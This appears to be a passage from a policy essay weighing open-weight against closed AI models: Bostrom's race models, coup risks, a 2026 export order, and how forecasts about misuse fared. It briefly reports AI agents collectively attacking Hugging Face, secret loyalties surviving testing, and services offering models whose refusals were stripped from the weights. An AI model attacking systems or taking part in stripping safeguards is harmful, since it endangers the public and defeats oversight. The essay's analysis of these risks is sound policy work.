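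Most of this difference comes from the terms of access, which a law could change. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, while the evaluators depend on an invitation. Legislators could let evaluators choose their own staff, demand records, interview employees in private and publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. Some redactions would still be reasonable, since details of training methods can help competitors and details of weaknesses can help attackers.

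A harder problem is that readers would still have to trust the assessors. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An AI assessor often has to make a judgement where a bank's auditor would apply established standards. If the company redacts the evidence, other experts cannot check that judgement. If the weights are published, they can at least repeat the tests of the model itself.

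Giving outside assessors access to a closed model could therefore show them most of what publishing its weights would, and more about the developer's conduct, while leaving the developer able to correct the model. The voluntary arrangements of 2026 fall well short of this. Open-weight developers also need outside assessors, and need them before publication, because afterwards the developer cannot correct the model for everyone. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but they had no power to delay the release.

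## Does openness spread power or tighten the race?

A developer that takes an assessor's advice and slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Openness changes how large such leads are, so it affects how much time a careful developer has and how much power the winner of a race could gain. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the first academic paper to address this directly, as far as its author knew.

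Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code and research findings as soon as practicable. Publishing weights goes further, because it gives rivals the product of an expensive training run, but it doesn't give them the chips to train the next model. So it narrows the gap in what people can use more than the gap in what they can build.

### Two problems and three pathways

Bostrom considers how openness would affect two problems that extremely advanced AI would create. The control problem is how to design systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions empowered by these systems use them for the common good. An AI that worked perfectly for a dictator would solve the control problem but make the political problem worse.

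Openness may speed up AI development, since researchers can build on one another's work. Faster development would bring the benefits sooner, which matters a great deal to people alive now, because almost 1% of them die each year. It might also produce AI in time to prevent another catastrophe, such as nuclear war. But it would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety research would also gain less from openness than other AI research would, because safety researchers are likely to publish most of their work anyway. Bostrom gives these effects little weight because he expects openness to change the speed of progress only modestly.

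Openness may also bring more outsiders into AI development. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get less feedback on safety. Outsiders may correct that bias, and may care more about the public good than about making the system stronger. Governments that know how far AI has advanced can prepare for what is coming or take over a leading project.

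The third pathway is that openness makes the race closer, and here the same change helps with one problem and harms the other.

### What a lead is good for

Suppose, to use Bostrom's example, that an AI needs six months of safety work that nobody can do until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a hypothetical lead of twelve months can do the work and still launch first. If everybody publishes their algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and the lead might shrink to, say, three months. If the leader then stops for six months, someone else can launch first, perhaps without having done the work.

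A close race also discourages safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead could use the safe one and stay ahead while looking for a better method.

The number of competitors matters too. If each developer near the front has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. Twenty developers would also find it harder than three to agree on restraint.

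A shorter lead partly helps with the political problem. A twelve-month lead in superhuman AI might let a developer dominate everyone else, while a three-month lead is less likely to. But the developer could also use its lead to pause, so openness cannot remove the chance of a takeover without also removing the chance of a pause. Whether a shorter lead is safer therefore depends largely on who is likely to be in front and what they would do with the time.

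Bostrom concludes that a closer race would probably increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He thinks this holds even for the political problem, because a closer race makes a singleton less likely. This is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government. A singleton could stop people from using a technology that favours attack over defence, whereas in a world of many independent powers somebody would eventually use it. It could also protect digital minds, if these can suffer. Competing owners would otherwise keep copying their digital workers until each copy earned only the cost of its hardware and electricity.

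Bostrom acknowledges in a note that people who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to welcome a close race. A future civilisation might be so wealthy that a small share would be enough for anyone, so each person's main concern would be not being left out. People who think a permanent tyranny is more likely than a fatal accident may also accept a tighter race to prevent that tyranny.

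### Computing power and ideas

Whether openness favours today's powerful institutions depends on which ingredient of AI is scarce. If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, which governments and the rich can obtain most easily. Bostrom thought a single company was more likely to make a critical discovery alone than to own most of the world's computers, so in this case openness would leave influence distributed roughly as wealth and political power already are.

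If good ideas are scarce, openness helps small groups compete. Bostrom gives a deliberately simple model in which a group needs several key ideas to succeed. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea in time. A team of ten then has a 65% chance of finding each one. If each side has to find five ideas by itself, the team succeeds 12% of the time and the lone researcher once in 100,000 attempts. If others have published four of the five, the team's chance rises to 65% and the lone researcher's to 10%.

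In 2017 Bostrom could not tell which ingredient of AI development would be scarce. The cost of training a leading model and the struggle over advanced chips suggest that it has mostly been computing power. If so, open weights let many people use AI, but control of the most advanced models remains with large companies and the states that can supply or regulate them.

### Many AIs with the same flaw

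Musk and Altman hoped that many AIs would keep any single one from doing great harm. Bostrom replies that a large number of AIs might not act in humanity's interest, just as competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them. AIs built from the same published code might also share a flaw and fail together. Openness would probably increase the number of developers but make their systems more alike, so its effect on diversity is unclear.

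The July attack on Hugging Face gives this objection some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the OpenAI agents as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack instead of preventing it, but they all belonged to one closed developer. The incident shows that having many AIs does not by itself provide a check. It does not show whether AIs from different companies would have resisted one another.

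### Which forms of openness help

Bostrom's answer varies with what a developer publishes.

| What the developer shares | Likely benefit | Likely cost | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Others can adopt and improve them | Small, unless they reveal how to build stronger systems | Good |
| Goals, values and governance | Projects with widely shared goals gain support, and rivals have less to fear | Few | Generally good |
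| Abilities and forecasts | Society can prepare and supervise | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Science and source code | Faster progress, outside help, less chance of monopoly | A closer race at the end | Good now, doubtful near the most dangerous stage |

Only the first two look good by nearly every measure. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) summarises the pattern as a difference between strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and technical information, such as code. Krakovna suggests publishing the part of a program that states its objective while withholding the part that pursues it, so the public could check whether the objective represents society's values. Today's language models have no readable part that states their objective. Some companies publish a document describing how they want their model to behave, but readers cannot tell from it whether the model behaves that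 way.

A developer could publish its work now and stop later, when the danger is greater. But Bostrom points out that a reversible policy doesn't guarantee that a company will share its most powerful AI. OpenAI's private plan to become less open and Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark behind an interface support his point. Publishing a model's weights firmly commits a developer to sharing that model, but no others.

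### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the fear of racing mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

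A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1, and doesn't mind who wins if e is 0. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The teams settle on levels of safety that none of them would gain by changing alone. When no team knows any capability, even its own, the risk of disaster is:

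1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With any more precautions, it would give the runner-up a reason to undercut it. The table shows the average risk for two teams in two situations.

| What the teams know | Strong enmity, skill matters (e = 1, μ = 2) | Weaker enmity, risk-taking matters (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
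|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both situations. In the first, shared information is the most dangerous condition, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops most of its precautions. In the second, sharing is safer than private knowledge, because a leader that sees it has a comfortable lead takes precautions it would not otherwise risk. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that teams should hide their progress from one another.

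The information here is only about how capable the teams are, as a published test score would be. Publishing code or weights changes those capabilities. Sharing code would narrow the spread between teams, which lowers μ, and might add competitors. With two teams, known capabilities and e at 1, halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Increasing the number of teams to five while keeping μ at 2 raises it by almost the same amount.

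Openness might also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to build trust. With two teams and public information, the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to enmity, e. If sharing halved both, the risk would stay at 42%. So openness can be dangerous or harmless in this model, depending on how much goodwill it creates. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to examine a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits, which is another way to make a rival's victory less threatening.

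Several assumptions matter for the result about information:

- Only one team wins, and a disaster hurts all of them equally.
- Teams cannot make binding agreements, and no government restrains them.
- Knowing a rival's capability doesn't help a team copy its work or find its safety faults.
- Every precaution costs speed.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also assumes that racing means giving up some safety for advantage. Amodei thinks this is only partly true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that careful practices attract staff and customers, so rivals copy them in what he calls a "race to the top". This could happen with practices that outsiders notice and value, but it is less plausible for a six-month pause that lets a competitor launch first.

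Real companies fall between the theoretical model's information conditions because they can test each other's released AI models but not the ones used only internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) represents this by letting rivals see a new ability only after a delay. When developers publish weights, outsiders can measure the released model more accurately, but they learn little about its successor.

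### When concentration is the greater danger

Bostrom's worry about close races assumes that a leader with time to spare might use it well, but others fear what that leader would do. A coup today needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers political leaders, military officials and the heads of AI projects the most likely plotters. It describes three dangers: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to AI abilities useful in a coup.

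Openness would reduce some of these risks more than others. Wide release reduces exclusive access, provided others have the computers to run the models. Outsiders can examine published weights for secret loyalties, but hidden behaviour can survive extensive testing. Nor can outsiders learn from the weights what orders a company or an army gives its own copies. Companies use models internally before releasing them, so a group could still act in the months before others have the same abilities. Wide access could also help plotters outside the government, who would need fewer accomplices to disable a country's communications at the right moment.

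*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the teaching group fast.ai, makes a stronger case for openness. It argues that restrictions would not stop rich or ruthless groups, who could train their own models or get other people's through bribery, blackmail or theft. Everyone else would go without, and the few with access could become more powerful than any state. The claim that restrictions would not stop such groups is convincing for major governments. But the case for openness also requires that ordinary people with downloaded models could resist these groups, who would still have far more computing power.

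Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that even the most open AI leaves the resources for building and running large systems in a few companies' hands, and that "open" is often a marketing term. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, and explicitly rejects openness regardless of the consequences. Unlike publishing weights, such a commons would address the scarcity of computing power.

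Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 report on open-sourcing highly capable models, argues that people mean several things by "democratising" AI. In an interview with Filan (2023), Seger said these include letting more people use AI, help develop it, share in its profits, and have a say in how society governs it. Publishing weights clearly serves the first two. It doesn't distribute profits, and it may reduce the public's say, since a company that publishes a model makes an irreversible decision for everyone. If most citizens would have voted to withhold the model, the company exercises concentrated power by releasing it.

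Seger told the Carnegie Council that "AI" covers too many technologies for one answer, from narrow, cheap systems that pose little risk to models that cost billions. The argument for public control is weak because it depends on institutions that most countries lack. Few countries give citizens any say over the release of a model, and most of the people a release affects live outside the developer's country. For those people, having their own copy of the model may be the only share of power available.

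### The access order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, foreign users of Anthropic's models learned how little control they had over their access. In a letter, the US Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the legal details, and *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

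The government was reacting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the order.

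The order shows that a closed model concentrates power in the government that can command its developer, as well as in the company. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, and notes that the department had long advised that remote access to software was not an export. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as punishment, since the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Nobody could have cut off access to a model that users had already downloaded. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and foreign users who saved a copy can keep it whatever the US or Chinese government decides.

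But if the flaw had been serious, the same power to withdraw a model would have protected people. Amodei's company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to the lack of a transparent legal process. The episode is good evidence that closed models make their users dependent. It does little to show that openness would have given those users equal power, because in June they could not download any model as capable as the ones they had lost.

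### Chips, distillation and Chinese models

The case for American chip controls also depends on computing power being the scarce input. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei argues that China makes too few advanced chips to build more powerful models than the United States unless it can buy or smuggle American chips. Distillation partly gets around this limit because it needs much less computing power. He believes it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

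The US government has not followed this strategy consistently. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained on X in June that the government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain. Distillation is also disputed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics call it a standard part of AI development and say Anthropic is badly placed to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

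Chinese open models help followers, because a company that starts from Kimi or GLM avoids most of the cost of training. But the strength of these models doesn't prove that openness tightens the race. Published research, distillation, American chips, the developers' own discoveries and state support may all have helped their developers get close to the frontier, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Distillation could help keep the race close even if nobody published weights. Amodei considers open weights far less important here than the backing of an authoritarian state.

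The American companies are a better comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep their strongest models closed, yet Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Closed development has not produced the long leads that would make pausing easy. Earlier openness may be part of the reason, since Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every competitor could build on it. If so, companies that close their research now cannot recover the leads they might once have had.

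The race may also affect how open companies are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Companies have become more secretive as competition has intensified, and someone looking only at the dates could wrongly conclude that secrecy caused the race.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developer intends. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies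 are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is so low because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and existing models during the six weeks, then use what they learn in the postponed training.

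Both statements can be true, because six weeks may be expensive for a company without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. A rule that affects research directly would change that timing more. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, compared with the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

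Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence for Bostrom's point that a leading developer can use its lead for safety. It also shows how little of that lead one company will give up alone. Amodei still rejects a full pause, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, and one reader of the announcement asked whether the company had just reached a natural break between training runs.

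This does not show that closed development caused the delay. An open-weight developer can also postpone training, and being closed did not lead OpenAI to pause early. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Closed development made the difference only if Anthropic would have refused to wait had its earlier weights been public and its competitors therefore closer behind. That is plausible, but a single decision with several possible motives cannot prove it.

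Some staff at the leading companies consider voluntary delays too weak. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace together. An agreement to do so would need inspectors who can see how far each developer has got. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous. But the model leaves out agreements, and no developer could trust an agreement without a way to check that its rivals were complying.

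## How earlier predictions fared

Decisions about releasing models or slowing down rest largely on forecasts, and both sides have been making them since at least 2019. A forecast is easy to check if it states what will happen, by when, and how to tell whether it has happened. Hardly any of the well-known forecasts about open models state all three, but enough has happened to judge most of them roughly.

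### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own reproduction of it, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. But in November OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the versions already available, and there has been no known serious harm from GPT-2 since.

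OpenAI had said only that misuse could happen, without giving a probability or a date, so no outcome could strictly have proved it wrong. It was too pessimistic about this model but fairly accurate about what people would eventually do with language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, counted 49 sites full of AI-written articles in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. NewsGuard recognised many of them by leftover stock phrases from chatbots such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on closed models, so withholding weights did not prevent this kind of misuse.

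Critics of later warnings often cite the warnings about GPT-2 as a false alarm. But delaying the full model's release did little harm, and sensible precautions against unlikely dangers usually look unnecessary afterwards.

### Pandemic agents

In June 2023, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT reported that, in an hour, chatbots had given students without scientific training the names of four possible pandemic viruses and advice on obtaining them. In October, a team that included Esvelt extended the argument to open weights in *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* Seventeen hackathon participants tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They used Meta's Llama 2 and a copy that the team had fine-tuned, for a few hundred dollars, to remove its refusals. The original model generally refused to help, while the altered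 one gave some participants nearly all the key information.

Neither experiment had a comparison group with only an internet connection. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn focused on this problem in *Propaganda or Science*, a November 2023 critique of the papers that advocates of restrictions were citing. 1a3orn objected that most of these papers showed that a model could repeat public information but did not test whether a search engine would have done as well. 1a3orn also pointed out that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of the research and the advocacy. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a late 2023 post that supported restrictions and proposed strict conditions for publishing weights, also criticised the hackathon for lacking such a comparison group.

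Two studies in January 2024 made the missing comparison between people with only the internet and people who also had a language model. RAND's study followed twelve small teams for seven weeks and found no significant difference. OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one biology course. Those with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

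Most reviewers found the evidence reassuring. In May 2024, in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on chatbots and specialised biological AI tools. They found many of the studies speculative or weak in method, and concluded that existing systems posed no immediate risk.

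Developers' assessments changed within months. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May because it could no longer rule out such help, and OpenAI took a similar step in July. By 2026, language models clearly improved novices' answers to written biology problems, but Active Site's trial found no clear gain in their laboratory work.

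The critics were right that the evidence of 2023 didn't support the warning. But the warning was about future models, as the October paper's title makes plain, so the null results from tests of GPT-4 could not refute it. No attacker is publicly known to have made a pandemic agent with the help of an open model, and whether one could is still unknown.

### Abuse imagery

Warnings about open image models came true quickly. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. The company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told The Verge that harmful creations would be a very small percentage of total use. In September, US congresswoman Anna Eshoo wrote to White House officials that people were already using the model to make violent images and pornography, some of it showing real people, and urged the officials to act.

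The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, studied one dark-web forum in September 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. Analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 criminal under British law. The forum's users mainly discussed open image models, which they could adapt and run at home unobserved. The IWF also found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

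These figures count only what analysts found, and the annual totals do not show which model made each item, so they cannot establish how much of the increase open models caused. There is reason to expect that open models caused much of it, because developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who opposed restrictions on open language models, accepted that open image models had already proved riskier than closed ones. They contrasted Stable Diffusion with a closed Microsoft tool, which Microsoft quickly fixed after people used it to make fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift.

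Closed models have caused the same harm when their owners allowed it. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI could restrict the feature because the model was on its own servers, but it did so only after protests and threats from regulators.

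Mostaque may have been right about the percentage, but a tiny share of billions of images is still a very large number. His prediction was a poor guide to the harm because it was about the share of uses, not the number of victims. Public training data, one form of openness, did help expose a related fault. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on images from LAION-5B, a list of links to pictures on the web. Because the list was public, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could search it, and in December 2023 he reported that it linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse.

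This warning was easier to confirm than the one about pandemics because someone misusing a model to make pictures needs only a home computer, and the picture itself does the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still has to succeed in a laboratory after getting a model's help.

### "Open models will stay far behind"

*Thoughts on open source AI* argued that if closed models stayed well ahead of open ones, they could guard against anything an open model might do. Its author used a two-year lag as an illustration, and judged Llama 2 slightly worse than GPT-3.5, which had come out about 20 months before the post. The author expected open models to keep trailing but endorsed the argument as a whole only about 50%.

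The prediction that closed models would keep a lead over open ones was correct, but the lead shrank. Epoch AI estimated it at about a year in November 2024 and three months in October 2025, and most broad measurements in 2026 gave three to six months. These estimates used different methods, which makes the rate of decline uncertain but is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

People who expected open models to win were also wrong. In May 2023, a Google engineer predicted in a leaked memo that open-source developers would outcompete both Google and OpenAI. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta expected its Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. This prediction was unusually easy to check, and it was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor more accurately predicted that the gap between open and closed models would probably close or narrow. They cited Meta's plan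 to spend $10 billion on computing power, but Chinese companies did most of the catching up.

More recent forecasts also became outdated quickly. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published by *Interconnects*, that the best open-weight models still could not work robustly as agents in diverse situations. On 22 June, he called Z.ai's new model a step change in this area (*GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). In an April audio essay for *Interconnects*, Lambert had predicted more cautiously that open models would not keep up in every area. That has held so far, since they trail by more on private tests than on public ones.

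*Thoughts on open source AI* also predicted that people would probably have concrete evidence of danger before open models became dangerous, because closed models of similar ability would reveal it first. This happened with hacking, where Mythos Preview demonstrated the ability in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to matching it in August. But the post proposed forbidding publication until society had prepared, even if this took a decade, and in 2026 nobody had the authority to enforce such a rule on Z.ai.

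One reader of the post warned that better fine-tuning and software tools might suddenly make a model dangerous after its developer had published it, which is harder to plan for. The reader put the chance at perhaps 1% to 5%. GLM-5.3 gives the idea some support. In an Anthropic test, it took full control of a program in 4% of attempts, while GLM-5.2 never did, according to Blog Donweb. The two models share a base model, and the difference came from further training. In principle, someone else with Z.ai's methods and computers could have produced the same improvement from weights that were already public.

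### "Leading Western laboratories will stay open"

Many supporters of openness expected that at least one leading Western laboratory, Meta, would keep releasing its models openly. Zuckerberg gave a commercial reason in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the July 2024 letter that contained the forecast about Llama. He argued that Meta did not earn its money by selling access to models, so giving them away would not reduce its income. Meta kept the policy in that form for less than two years.

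| Date | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published Llama 3.1, including a version with 405 billion weights, and committed itself to open development |
| April 2025 | Published two Llama 4 models and announced a larger one, Behemoth, whose release it later postponed |
| July 2025 | Said, in a letter by Zuckerberg about superintelligence, that it would have to be careful about what it chose to publish |
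| April 2026 | Offered Muse Spark only through an interface |
| By October 2026 | Had published the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open |

Meta returned to open weights, but with conditions. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, Lambert (2026) listed Muse Spark Open among models whose custom licences are not open-source licences. Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Meta once their revenue passes $20 million, and users must follow Meta's acceptable-use rules.

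Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In an April 2024 interview, he said that Meta might stop if a model's abilities changed in kind and publishing it no longer seemed responsible. That makes the policy hard to judge against his own words. It does count against anyone who treated Meta's openness as permanent, because the company could end it with a decision that no outsider could block.

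Competition from open models led OpenAI to return partly to open releases. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August the company published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, but it kept its strongest models closed. Zuckerberg also predicted in 2024 that most developers would begin to use mainly open models. This has come true on OpenRouter, but the most popular models there are Chinese.

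### "Safeguards can be built in"

Meta said in July 2023 that it had made the chat version of Llama 2 safer through fine-tuning and extensive testing. Anyone with the weights could try to remove those safeguards, and in October Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety training from a version with 13 billion weights for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities.

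Developers have kept making similar assurances, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and other people still remove the models' refusals. Misusers who can't afford the hardware to run the altered models can now rent access to them. The notes for a podcast by Lambert (2026), *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, link to two services that provide an interface to abliterated models, which are models whose refusals someone has deleted by editing the weights.

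The prediction that refusal training would keep open models safe has failed every serious test. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has lasted longer as a safeguard in experiments with small models, but no developer has shown that it would protect a leading model.

### Forecasts of epidemic risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, recorded predictions in a form that others can score. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting competitions) to estimate the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

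| Condition | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| No further assumption | 0.3% |
| AI reaches certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| The same abilities, but with closed, well-protected models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The median expert thought AI with these abilities would multiply the risk by five, and that the two safeguards together would remove most of the increase. The estimate for the safeguards combines both, so it can't be used to tell how much keeping models closed would help on its own. Screening stops an attacker from buying dangerous DNA, whichever model gave the advice.

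Most of the experts surveyed did not expect AI to match virologists on SecureBio's test until after 2030. When the researchers and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. That was within a few months of the survey and more than five years earlier than most of the experts had expected.

They seem to have made the opposite mistake about practical help. Before Active Site published its laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028, which suggests that they had expected AI to help novices more. Laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles, and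 the forecasters said that the chance of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five.

The estimates of epidemic risk will be very hard to score. If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, be only 53% confident in the lower one. For a long time, people will have to judge these forecasts mainly by indirect signs, such as test scores and laboratory trials.

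### GLM-5.3 after its release

GLM-5.3 offers a quicker test, because criminals attack computers every day and its weights have been public since 28 August 2026. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues warned that its lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", but added that defenders could benefit too. A week later, more than a month after the release, Lambert replied in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that there was little public evidence of any change.

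According to Blog Donweb, Lambert thought that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview, there would have been more incidents but the world would have been more or less fine. Lambert also observed that public reports attribute most known attacks involving AI to closed models rather than open ones. But Lambert admitted having much to learn about the security industry, and expected that finding the true answer would take years.

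The events of October made Lambert less certain. On the 25th, he and the AI evaluation specialist Florian Brand asked on the podcast whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity. The episode came days after the emergency over PHP and a security incident at LiteLLM, a tool that connects other software to AI models. Neither event has a publicly established link to GLM-5.3. Calif had used a closed model in its work on the PHP flaw, so that case shows more about what AI can do to old software than about what open weights add.

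People have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, and the fact that it never happened supports some scepticism about warnings of catastrophe. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe discusses why it didn't happen and why AI has so far favoured defenders. He still expects states to train open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful weapons. The old predictions also failed when skilled attackers were scarce, and large groups of AI agents could change that.

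### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a month without a visible attack should change someone's mind. It multiplies the credence in each view by how probable the outcome was under that view, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose an alarming view gave a 30% chance that the public would know of a serious attack with GLM-5.3 by early October, and a calm view gave 2%. These figures are invented, since neither side published any. Silence then had a probability of 70% on the alarming view and 98% on the calm one. For someone who began with equal credence in both:

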